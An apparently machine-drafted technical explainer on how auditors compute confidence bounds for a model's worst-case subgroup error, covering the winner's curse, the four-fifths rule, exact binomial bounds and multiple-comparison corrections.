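# Lower confidence bounds on a model's error in unknown subgroups

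## What a subgroup audit measures and what the two kinds of bound say

A subgroup audit tests how often a machine-learning model makes mistakes on particular kinds of case, such as women under 25 or side-view X-rays, rather than overall. Auditors run these tests on models for medicine, policing and criminal justice, where a model with a low average error can still have a high error on a small part of the population. They most want to know the model's error on the subgroup where it does worst. They can only estimate this error because they see a limited number of cases, and a confidence bound is the standard way to express the uncertainty. At a stated level of confidence, a lower bound means that the true error is at least a given value, and an upper bound means that it is at most a given value.

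NPL (2025), a report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory for the Home Office, evaluates the face-recognition software that compares images of suspects with those in the Police National Database. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes some results for the software at one of its lower settings. The false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. An auditor who sorted the cases by race alone would have reported 5.5% as the worst rate and missed that the rate for Black women was nearly twice as high.

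Averages can hide such groups when they are small, as a formula in *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows. Suppose a regulator tolerates 5% errors, and the model errs on 20% of one subgroup and on 2% of everyone else. The overall rate stays under 5% as long as the subgroup makes up less than a sixth of the population. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that decides which intensive-care alarms to suppress, with a guarantee that its overall risk stays within 5%. The overall risk did stay within that limit, but in the 6% of evaluations that lacked a usable pulse signal, the risk was 7.5% (16 in 213), compared with 2.9% (180 in 6,133) where every signal was present. Some events appear more than once in those counts, so they are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

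### The quantities in an audit

The auditor needs only an audit sample, not access to the model's internals. The sample consists of n labelled cases that the developer did not use in training, and the auditor counts the model's errors on them. The usual methods assume that these cases are random draws from the population of interest.

A subgroup G is the set of cases that a rule picks out. Its mass is its share of the population, and n_G is the number of its members in the audit sample. Its error rate, e(G), is the probability that the model errs on a random member of G. An auditor with limited data can only estimate e(G).

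The family of subgroups is the collection over which a guarantee is meant to hold. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a family as a set of functions, each of which returns 1 for members of its subgroup and 0 for everyone else. Families grow quickly with the number of protected attributes, and ten attributes give 1,024 subgroups if every combination counts as one. The auditor must fix the family by a rule before seeing the data. Otherwise, one could define a subgroup as the people the model got wrong, whose error rate is 100% by construction, and, as Kearns and colleagues remark, accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to them.

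The worst-case subgroup error is the largest e(G) in the family (or the supremum, if an infinite family has no largest value). Many audits also set a minimum mass, m, and ignore smaller subgroups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest basing m on the smallest group one wants to protect. In their example, a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the least common race among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data.

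### Two senses of "unknown"

A subgroup can be unknown in the sense that the auditor has every attribute on file but cannot tell which combination will turn out badly. In a toy example from Kearns and colleagues, a population is split evenly and independently by race and by sex, and a model gives a positive label only to Black men and white women. Men and women each get positive labels half the time, as do Black and white people, but Black women never get one. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in the warfarin data, where the error varied considerably across groups once they considered age and race together.

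In the other sense, nobody recorded who belongs to the subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) calls this hidden stratification and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Subgroup information is often missing. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 4% of AI medical devices with US approval came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% came with results by age.

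Grouping cases by recorded attributes may hide large differences in accuracy, even when the records are good. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images from an unusually well-annotated collection. Groups defined by the recorded attributes had accuracies between 0.80 and 0.94. They then clustered the images using the model's predictions and image features from a second model, and the accuracies of the 15 clusters ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Part of that spread reflects how common the condition was in each cluster (8% to 61%), but measures that do not depend on prevalence also varied widely. Two clusters with similar recorded attributes differed in accuracy by 6 percentage points.

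To bound e(G), an auditor must count the group's members and the errors among them, so an auditor facing the second problem first needs a way to compute membership. One way is to cluster the data, and another is to infer membership from proxies. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider models that predict a person's protected class from surname and location. A bound computed on a cluster or proxy group applies only to that group, whose members may not be the people the auditor had in mind. Kallus and colleagues therefore work out the full range of disparities consistent with the data.

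### Point estimates, bounds and confidence

Suppose G has 200 members in the audit sample and the model errs on 30 of them. The point estimate of e(G), which is the observed error rate with no allowance for chance, is 15%. A standard exact method for counts turns the same data into a lower confidence bound, L(G), of about 11% and an upper confidence bound, U(G), of about 20%. Each is a number computed from the sample:

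- L(G) ≤ e(G) with probability at least 1 − δ
- U(G) ≥ e(G) with probability at least 1 − δ

Here δ is the permitted failure probability (0.05 in the example), and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Many papers write α for δ, but Li and colleagues use α for the smallest mass.

The probability in these definitions describes the procedure for computing the bound. If the auditor drew a thousand fresh audit samples and computed L(G) from each, on average at least 950 of the values would lie at or below the true e(G). The true rate is fixed, but the bound varies from sample to sample. For the one sample the auditor has, the bound of 11% either is or is not below e(G), and the method assigns no probability to that. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, attribute this interpretation to Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence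 intervals in the 1930s.

Confidence intervals are easy to misread. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. One statement was that the true value lies inside the interval with 95% probability. Only about 2% of participants rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the survey's wording, but later studies with the same questions also found high error rates.

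The stated confidence also depends on assumptions, and one that Greenland and colleagues list is that nobody uses the results to decide which analysis to present. An auditor who computes separate 95% lower bounds for 100 subgroups and reports the most alarming one violates this assumption. Each bound may fail 5% of the time, so the auditor should expect up to five of the 100 to fail, and a lower bound that fails makes its subgroup look worse than it is. The highest observed error rate is too high for the same reason. Simultaneous validity is a stronger property that addresses this problem by requiring all the bounds over the family to be correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, but the bounds are looser as a result.

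### One witness or a complete search

Given simultaneous validity, a lower bound on the worst case takes two lines. Let G* be the subgroup with the largest lower bound.

- L(G*) ≤ e(G*), because every bound in the family is valid.
- e(G*) ≤ the worst-case subgroup error, because G* belongs to the family.

So the largest L(G) is itself a lower bound on the worst-case subgroup error, at the same confidence. G* is then a witness subgroup, meaning an identified subgroup whose lower bound is also a lower bound on the worst-case error. The argument uses only the bound on G*, but the other bounds must also be valid because the auditor chose G* after looking at the data. An auditor who names a single subgroup beforehand needs only an ordinary bound for that subgroup. The witness doesn't have to be the worst subgroup. If three lower bounds are 3%, 4% and 11%, the worst-case error is at least 11%,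 but the subgroup with the 4% bound may be a small one with a true error of 30%.

An upper bound on the worst-case error requires much more, because it must cover every subgroup in the family. If e(G) ≤ U(G) for every G in the family, then the worst-case error is at most the largest U(G). If even one subgroup has no bound, its error could be as high as 100%. Upper bounds of 6%, 8% and 20% on three of four subgroups therefore don't limit the worst-case error across all four.

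This is the difference between "there exists" and "for all", and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on it. The null hypothesis is that every subgroup above a minimum mass meets a performance threshold, and the alternative is that at least one does not. Finding one bad subgroup refutes the null hypothesis, but passing a targeted set of tests does not establish it.

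Adding unrecorded subgroups to the family can raise the worst-case error but cannot lower it, so a valid lower bound from the recorded subgroups also holds for the larger family. An upper bound is guaranteed to hold only if the auditor can also bound the error in the added subgroups.

Auditors usually compare these bounds with a tolerance. A flag is a finding that a subgroup's error exceeds the tolerance, and it requires L(G) to be above the tolerance. A certificate is a finding that the error is below the tolerance, and it requires U(G) to be below the tolerance. The subgroup with 30 errors in 200 gets a flag at a tolerance of 10% and a certificate at 25%. At 15% it gets neither, and the auditor has to report that. An audit with no flags may have had little power, the probability of detecting a subgroup whose error is at a stated level. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability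 to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that auditors report power and their adjustment for multiple comparisons instead of relying on point estimates alone.

### Bounds on error and bounds on accuracy

Much of the confusion about lower bounds comes from papers that measure success where others measure failure. Accuracy is one minus error, so a bound changes sides when the auditor translates it. If accuracy on G is at least A, then error on G is at most 1 − A, and a lower bound on accuracy is an upper bound on error. The example of 30 errors in 200 cases gives all four versions:

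| Bound on G | The same bound as error | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Error at least 11% | L(G) = 11% | A flag, at tolerances under 11% |
| Accuracy at most 89% | L(G) = 11% | A flag, at tolerances under 11% |
| Error at most 20% | U(G) = 20% | A certificate, at tolerances over 20% |
| Accuracy at least 80% | U(G) = 20% | A certificate, at tolerances over 20% |

Coverage is the share of cases in which a model's prediction interval, a range of plausible answers, contains the true one. Like accuracy, it is better when higher. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits intervals for the progression of Alzheimer's disease that met their 90% target overall but had an observed coverage of 83% among patients with more severe impairment. For these patients, the intervals missed 17% of the time, when the target allowed 10%. Because 83% is a point estimate, showing that true coverage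 is below target would require an upper bound on coverage below 90%, or equivalently a lower bound on the miss rate above 10%. A lower bound on coverage would instead limit how bad the shortfall could be.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) give a procedure for computing simultaneous bounds over large families of subgroups. They take the average of any performance score over a subgroup G, subtract a target value, and derive a lower bound on the difference. They concede that lower-bounding a disparity "may seem counterintuitive", and their first example is about coverage, where high scores are good. From a synthetic audit sample of 4,000 cases, they bounded the coverage of 90% prediction sets on 1,275 stretches of the input range at once. With 95% confidence, coverage was at least 80.2% on every stretch of length 1, which limits harm because the sets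 miss at most 19.8% of the time on any such stretch.

Their other opening example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The score is 1 when COMPAS labels someone high-risk who does not reoffend within two years, so high scores are bad. Cherian and Candès looked for demographic groups whose false positive rate exceeded the average by more than 5 percentage points. Here a lower bound on the difference above 5 points is evidence of harm, and they flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25. They reason that a false flag does less damage than a false certificate, so they accept a weaker guarantee for flags than simultaneous validity. In large samples, no more than 10% of the flags are false on average. A reader who wants to use one of those flags as a witness would need a separate bound for it.

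## Why the highest observed error rate misleads

Suppose a model has a true error rate of exactly 10% in every subgroup, so its worst-case subgroup error is also 10%. If an auditor samples 8,000 cases, divided into 200 separate subgroups of 40, and reports the highest observed subgroup error rate, that rate will typically be 25%.

The binomial distribution explains why. If the model errs on each of 40 cases independently with probability 0.1, the chance of exactly k errors is

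P(k errors) = C(40, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 40. The average is 4 errors. Adding up the terms from k = 10 upwards gives a chance of 0.00506, about 1 in 200, that a particular subgroup has at least 10. With 200 subgroups, the chance that none of them gets that far is (1 − 0.00506)^200, or 36%, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. Ten is both the median and the most likely number of errors in the worst subgroup, and in 88% of audits the number is 9, 10 or 11. Only 4% of audits produce a highest observed rate of 20% or less, and even 20% is double the truth.

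Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The observed rate of any one subgroup is right on average, but the highest observed rate is too high because it is partly the result of bad luck. Another 40 cases from that subgroup would on average contain 4 errors again. Testing the chosen subgroup on fresh cases is one of several ways to correct for the selection.

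The subgroup with the highest observed error rate is also often not the one with the highest true rate. If one of the 200 subgroups has a true error rate of 20% and the others have 10%, that subgroup alone has the highest observed rate in only 18% of audits, and it ties for the highest in another 11%.

The same noise distorts measures of the overall spread between groups. In the original example, the true rates are identical, yet the observed rates have a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show mathematically that many common measures of disparity between groups are biased, and they propose an unbiased estimate of the variance across groups. On one real dataset, the biased measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups, which disappeared after the correction.

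### More subgroups and smaller subgroups

The overstatement grows with the number of subgroups, but it depends much more on their size. If every subgroup has 40 cases, the median highest rate is 20% with 20 subgroups, 25% with 200 and 30% with 2,000. For K subgroups of n_G cases that share a true error rate e, a rule of thumb for the gap between the highest observed rate and the truth is

√(2 × e(1 − e) × ln K / n_G)

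which comes to 15 percentage points in the example. Because K enters only through its logarithm, going from 200 subgroups to 400 widens the gap by about 6%, whereas halving the size of each subgroup widens it by about 40%.

An auditor who divides a fixed sample more finely does both at once. Here are the same 8,000 cases, with a true error rate of 10% throughout:

| Subgroups | Cases in each | Median highest observed error rate |
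|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 13% |
| 80 | 100 | 18% |
| 200 | 40 | 25% |
| 400 | 20 | 35% |
| 800 | 10 | 50% |

Real audits may have to cover more subgroups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 subgroups in a European example with only six attributes, and they consider that number conservative. The 8,000 cases would give each subgroup about three members. Even with a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the model would have a more than 90% chance of erring on all three members of at least one subgroup, in which case the auditor would report a worst error rate of 100%.

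### Fixed thresholds and the four-fifths rule

Auditors often compare observed rates with a fixed cut-off, and the best-known one comes from US employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies will generally regard the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group "as evidence of adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

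The ratio alone does not account for sample size. Suppose the highest rate is 50%, measured on thousands of applicants, which puts the cut-off at 40%. A group of 10 applicants with the same true chance of selection has a 17% chance of falling below the cut-off, which happens if 3 or fewer are selected. A group of 10,000 with 4,100 selections is above the cut-off, although chance could not plausibly produce a 9-point gap in so many people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes both failures as typical of point estimates, which give false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The four-fifths comparison also has its own winner's curse, because the reference group is whichever one has the highest observed rate. That rate is probably too high, which makes every other group look worse.

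Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a difference that fails the four-fifths rule might not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller difference may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Machine learning versions of the rule tend to drop these exceptions. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that flags any difference in rates above 0.2, whether the group has 10 members or 10,000. This version also subtracts the rates instead of taking their ratio, which can change the result. Selection rates of 30% and 45% fail the four-fifths rule, since 30 is two-thirds of 45, but they differ by only 0.15 and would not be flagged.

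The four-fifths rule's legal standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's reading of the Civil Rights Act is unconstitutional, and its criticism included the guidelines that contain the rule. The opinion does not amend the Act or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The commission also plans to rescind its own interpretive rules in the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

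### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed cut-off with a hypothesis test. They take the share of positive decisions in a subgroup, subtract the share among everyone else, and ask whether chance could explain the difference. If the subgroup and the rest of the sample each contain at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions, they use the standard large-sample interval, which is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They flag the subgroup if the interval excludes zero.

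That interval is unreliable for small groups. If all five members of a group get the same decision, for example, the usual formula gives a sampling error of zero for the group's rate. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian method for these groups. They start from a flat prior, which favours no particular values of the rates, update it with the observed counts, and simulate thousands of differences from the result. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

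Ferrara and colleagues also work out how much evidence a group of a given size can provide. If the model gives negative decisions to half the population, a group of 10 needs at least 9 negative decisions before the test flags it as disadvantaged. If 90% of the population gets negative decisions, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative decisions. A group with the ordinary 90% rate would produce 35 negatives in a row with probability 0.9^35, or 2.5%, which is the most a two-sided 5% test allows on each side. Groups below the minimum size fall in what they call the "no-power" zone, where even the most extreme disparity would not be statistically significant.

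A Bayesian interval lacks the coverage guarantee of a confidence bound, so the test can flag small groups too often. When 30% of the population gets negative decisions, the test flags a group of 10 with 6 negatives. A group whose true rate is also 30% has a 4.7% chance of 6 or more negatives, nearly twice the 2.5% that an exact test would permit. The test also handles one subgroup at a time, so an auditor who runs it on hundreds of subgroups still needs to adjust for multiple testing.

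### Significant excess

A test gives only a yes or no for each subgroup. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on the size-adaptive intervals to define a graded score, the significant excess. Take a disparity between a subgroup G and everyone else, such as a difference in error rates, and let ℓ and u be the lower and upper ends of a 95% interval for it. The significant excess is

- max(0, ℓ) if the observed disparity is zero or positive
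- max(0, −u) if the observed disparity is negative

This score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. An observed gap of 12 percentage points scores 5 if the interval runs from 5 to 19, and 0 if it runs from −3 to 27. For a subgroup with a higher error rate than everyone else, the score is therefore a lower confidence bound on the disparity, with negative values set to zero.

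*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* averages this score over all subgroups to compare models. An auditor interested in the worst case would look at the largest score instead, but that score would still be subject to a milder form of the winner's curse, because the intervals are not adjusted for the number of subgroups.

In one simulation, the chance of detecting a real difference in error rates depended strongly on group size. The difference was built into the simulation, with the model missing 15% of positive cases in a large reference group and 30% in smaller groups. A likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level detected the gap about 9% of the time in groups with 5 positive cases, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. A wider gap would have needed fewer cases to detect. About half the members of each group were positive cases, so the groups were roughly twice as large as these counts.

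The 9% is close to no detection, because in a companion experiment the same test certified about 7% of groups that had no planted gap. In 6 of 10 runs, it wrongly certified at least one of the ten groups without a gap.

### What an auditor gains from lower bounds

Suppose an audit of 200 subgroups finds the highest error rate, 25%, in a subgroup with 10 errors in 40 cases. The developer can reply that a model with a 10% error rate everywhere would produce a figure at least that high in most such audits, so the finding doesn't show that any subgroup fares worse than the rest. Simultaneously valid lower bounds account for the number of subgroups searched. For this subgroup, such a bound is below the true rate of 10%, whereas an ordinary 95% lower bound, which ignores the other 199 subgroups, is about 14%, above the true rate. When a simultaneously valid bound exceeds the tolerance, the developer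 can still question the data or the labels but can no longer attribute the result to chance in a search of many subgroups.

Ranking subgroups by lower bound also changes their order. A subgroup with 3 errors in 10 cases (30%) ranks above the earlier example with 30 errors in 200 (15%) by observed rate. Their exact 95% lower bounds, computed separately, are about 9% and 11%, so the larger subgroup now ranks first. An auditor who can investigate only a few subgroups would do better to start with the larger one, because there is stronger evidence that its error rate is high.

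A poorly chosen interval can put tiny groups back at the top. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, researchers trained a model to reduce a score based on the large-sample standard error. In groups with fewer than 10 positive cases, that standard error could shrink almost to zero and inflate the score about fortyfold. The affected groups made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty that training was meant to reduce.

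False alarms do harm when developers act on them. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people, the same researchers audited about 31 subgroups and found on average only 0.3 certified gaps. They then trained models with a penalty on disparities. With a significance threshold in the penalty, the model's log-loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed near 0.53 over a wide range of penalty strengths. Without the threshold, it rose to about 0.69, the score from giving everyone a probability of 50%. In simulated data, a penalty on raw gaps cut the average gap in the smallest groups by 9.0 percentage points in the training data but by only 3.7 points in the test data, so much of the apparent improvement came from fitting noise. These experiments concern training rather than auditing, but a developer who responds to a list of unreliable findings also risks fitting noise.

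### The objection from small minorities

If small groups get low bounds because they are small, an audit that ranks and flags groups by their lower bounds will tend to pass over small minorities, who may need it most. Under the principle that Himmelreich and colleagues call minimal justice, a standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially not for groups that have historically faced discrimination.

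The criticism of lowering the standard mainly concerns a metric from Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies a group's disparity by its share of the population. If the product must stay below 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because a model could pass even if it erred on every member of that group and on nobody else.

Lower bounds don't have this defect, because the tolerance is the same for every group and the width of the interval depends on the number of cases sampled, whatever the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues conclude the same about their own tests. If the required accuracy is 70%, an observed accuracy below 67% in 1,000 cases is enough to reject the model, no matter how small a minority those 1,000 people are.

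They do concede a related problem. What they call the optimist's test presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and an auditor who flags subgroups by lower bounds on error is applying a test of this kind. For an observed accuracy m in a group of n_G cases, the model passes at any required accuracy up to

m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n_G)

With an observed accuracy of 60%, that limit is 63% in a group of 1,000 and 85% in a group of 10. The same observed accuracy therefore passes a much higher standard in the small group, so a developer who suspects poor performance in a sparse group has a reason not to collect more data on it.

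Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this incentive in 18 datasets by training models on growing shares of the data. The limit generally rose as data accumulated, so more data seemed to help the developer. But the experiment is a poor guide to audits of a finished model, because the extra data was also used for training and could have improved the models. If the model stays the same, extra cases only narrow the interval, and the limit tends to fall towards the true accuracy, which gives the developer an incentive to test fewer cases.

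One remedy is to publish the lower bound with the observed rate and the number of cases. A subgroup with 3 errors in 10 cases has an observed rate of 30%, a lower bound of 9% and an upper bound of 61%. A reader who sees all of these figures will not mistake the low bound for good performance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends this kind of reporting for its own score, along with an analysis of how large a disparity the audit could have detected.

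It also recommends treating an uncertified subgroup as unresolved. The auditor can then collect more data, combine the subgroup with similar ones, or ask for safeguards that do not depend on statistical significance. Combining subgroups may hide a high error rate in one of them, because their error rates are averaged.

When a group is too small for any of this, the auditor can examine how the system makes decisions, using evidence such as the features it uses, the causal path from a protected attribute to the outcome, and documented practice. Ferrara describes a method in which the auditor computes how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's protected attribute from those contributions alone. If the second model predicts better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently, even if their overall rates of positive decisions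 are equal. This method does not give an error rate, but it needs no correct labels, so the auditor can use every member of a small group on file.

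## Exact bounds for a fixed list of subgroups

The ordinary lower bound for a subgroup named in advance also holds for every subgroup on a fixed list if the auditor computes it at a stricter confidence level.

### The exact bound for one subgroup

Suppose the named subgroup has 10 errors in 40 cases. If its true error rate were 10%, the chance of 10 or more errors would be 0.5%, and if it were 20%, the chance would be 27%. The chance rises steadily with the true rate and reaches 5% at a rate of 14.2%. At any lower rate, the chance would be below 5%, so the auditor rules those rates out and reports 14.2% as the 95% lower bound.

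In general, with k errors among n_G cases, L(G) is the value of p that solves

Σ (from j = k to n_G) C(n_G, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n_G − j) = δ

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, or simply the exact bound. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends it for reporting the error of any classifier on test data. Nobody needs to solve the equation by hand, because the sum on the left is also the cumulative probability of a beta distribution, as Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains. So

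- L(G) is the δ-quantile of Beta(k, n_G − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0
- U(G) is the (1 − δ)-quantile of Beta(k + 1, n_G − k), or 1 if k = n_G

In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 10, 31) returns the 14.2% lower bound. If the model is wrong on every member of the subgroup, the bound simplifies to δ^(1/n_G).

L(G) exceeds the true error rate e(G) only when the model makes so many errors that, at rate e(G), the probability of at least that many is below δ. Counts that high occur with probability below δ, whatever e(G) and n_G are, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance of failure is often well below δ because errors come in whole numbers. For example, with a true rate of 10% and 40 cases, the 95% bound fails when there are 8 or more errors, which happens 4.2% of the time. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) describes the exact bound's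 coverage as equal to 1 − δ, but for counts this is only the minimum.

In most audits n_G is random, because the auditor samples from the whole population and then counts the members of G. The bound is still valid. Once the auditor knows which cases belong to G, each of them is a random member of G, and the model errs on it with probability e(G), independently of the others. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ for every value of n_G, and so with probability at most δ overall. If n_G is zero, the lower bound is zero and the auditor learns nothing about e(G).

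The exact bound assumes that the sampled cases are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to the false alarms of a detector of AI-written text, and warns that documents with a common author or related prompts can invalidate it. Similarly, forty X-rays of five patients provide less evidence than forty X-rays of forty patients. The auditor must also fix the sample size beforehand, because stopping when the results look bad enough requires a different kind of bound.

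### Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds

Papers on machine learning often use a simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality. With q = k/n_G for the observed error rate,

L(G) = q − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n_G))

Langford derives the formula by loosening the exact bound in two steps. For any candidate rate p below q,

P(k or more errors) ≤ exp(−n_G × KL(q‖p)) ≤ exp(−2n_G × (q − p)²)

where KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is a measure of how far p is from q. Setting the last expression equal to δ and solving for p gives Hoeffding's bound. Each step can only overstate the chance of k errors, so the result is never higher than the exact bound. For 10 errors in 40, the exact bound is 14.2%, the middle expression gives 11.1%, and Hoeffding's bound is 5.6%. Most of the loss comes from the second step, which in effect treats every error rate as if it varied as much from sample to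 sample as a coin toss.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace that worst case with the variance observed in the data. Their bound, turned round to bound the error from below, is

L(G) = q − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n_G) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n_G − 1))

where V is the sample variance, which for errors counted as 0 or 1 is q(1 − q) × n_G/(n_G − 1). When errors are rare, V is close to q and the square root is much smaller than Hoeffding's. The last term shrinks quickly as the subgroup grows, but in a subgroup of 40 it is already 22 percentage points at δ = 0.05.

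The table compares the three lower bounds, first for a single subgroup and then with the correction for 200 subgroups derived below.

| Errors | Exact, 1 subgroup | Exact, 200 | Hoeffding, 1 | Hoeffding, 200 | Empirical Bernstein, 1 | Empirical Bernstein, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 40 | 14.2% | 6.7% | 5.6% | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |
| 30 in 200 | 11.0% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 3.8% | below 0 |
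| 100 in 10,000 | 0.84% | 0.69% | below 0 | below 0 | 0.64% | 0.37% |

The exact bound is the tightest in every row. Empirical Bernstein is tighter than Hoeffding only in the last row, where errors are rare and the sample is large.

The differences are just as large for upper bounds. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) test a system that recommends actions from medical images, and count an error when it recommends routine follow-up for a severe condition. It made no errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Because Li and Yu tested many candidate systems and groups at once, they allowed each test a failure probability of only about 0.000037. At that level, the upper bound on the error rate was 21.6% by the exact method, 34.8% by Hoeffding and 62.0% by empirical Bernstein. The sample variance is zero when there are no errors, so the entire 62.0% comes from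 the last term of the empirical Bernstein formula. None of the three bounds was low enough to certify an error rate below 5%. By symmetry, the lower bounds for a model that erred on all 42 cases would be 78.4%, 65.2% and 38.0%.

The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds are still useful because they hold for any score between 0 and 1. The exact binomial bound needs a count of errors, so it does not apply if, for example, an auditor grades each X-ray by the share of its pixels that the model mislabels.

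### Why normal approximations fail

Most introductory textbooks use the Wald interval, q ± z√(q(1 − q)/n_G), with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In a small subgroup, or where errors are rare, the distribution of the observed rate is lopsided, so the bell curve fits badly. The formula also estimates the sampling error from the same few errors, so an unusual sample can distort both the centre of the interval and its width.

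The formula does worst when a subgroup's observed error rate is 0% or 100%. It then gives a sampling error of zero, as it did for the group of five in the previous section, so its bounds equal the observed rate. For a subgroup with 3 errors in 3 cases, as in that section's European example, the formula's lower bound is 100%, but the exact lower bound is only 37%, even before any correction for the number of subgroups.

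Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that language-model evaluations have the same problem, since many specialised benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of questions. They simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts and also found the Wald interval among the least accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, conclude that textbook rules for when a sample is large enough cannot be trusted.

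At low error rates, both ends of the Wald interval tend to be too low (the lower bound is 13.7% for 10 errors in 40). In an audit, this makes the method more likely to wrongly certify a subgroup than to wrongly flag one, except in small subgroups where the model errs on nearly everyone.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which computes the sampling error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Both did well in their main simulation, but that simulation tested two-sided intervals and averaged over all true accuracies. A lower bound has to hold at the subgroup's true rate, and both methods can fail there.

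In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott tested one-sided bounds on samples of 30. The exact bound never fell short of its stated confidence, but the Wilson lower bound tended to do so at low rates. For example, with one error in 30 cases, the Wilson 95% lower bound is 0.75% and the exact one is 0.17%. If the true rate is 0.7%, the chance of at least one error in 30 is 19%, so the Wilson bound exceeds the true rate at least 19% of the time instead of 5%. A two-sided interval can hide such a failure, because too many misses on one side may be offset by too few on the other.

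The Bayesian lower bound is the δ-quantile of Beta(k + 1, n_G − k + 1), which is the exact bound for a sample with one more case and one more error. For 10 errors in 40 cases, it equals the exact bound for 11 errors in 41, which is 15.8%. With 40 cases and a true error rate of 10%, the Bayesian bound exceeds the true rate about 10% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. The extra error also helps explain why the flat-prior test in the previous section flagged small groups too often.

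The exact bound's disadvantage is modest by comparison. For 10 errors in 40, it is about 1.5 percentage points lower than the Wilson and Bayesian bounds. Thulin finds that the two-sided exact interval is wider than the usual large-sample interval by roughly 1/n_G, and notes that some regulators require exact intervals anyway. An auditor who claims at a stated confidence that a model fails a subgroup should probably use the exact bound despite this disadvantage.

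### From one subgroup to a list of K

Now suppose the auditor has a list of K subgroups and wants all K lower bounds to be correct at once. The simplest method is to compute each bound with a failure probability of δ/K instead of δ. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(at least one bound fails) ≤ K × (δ/K) = δ

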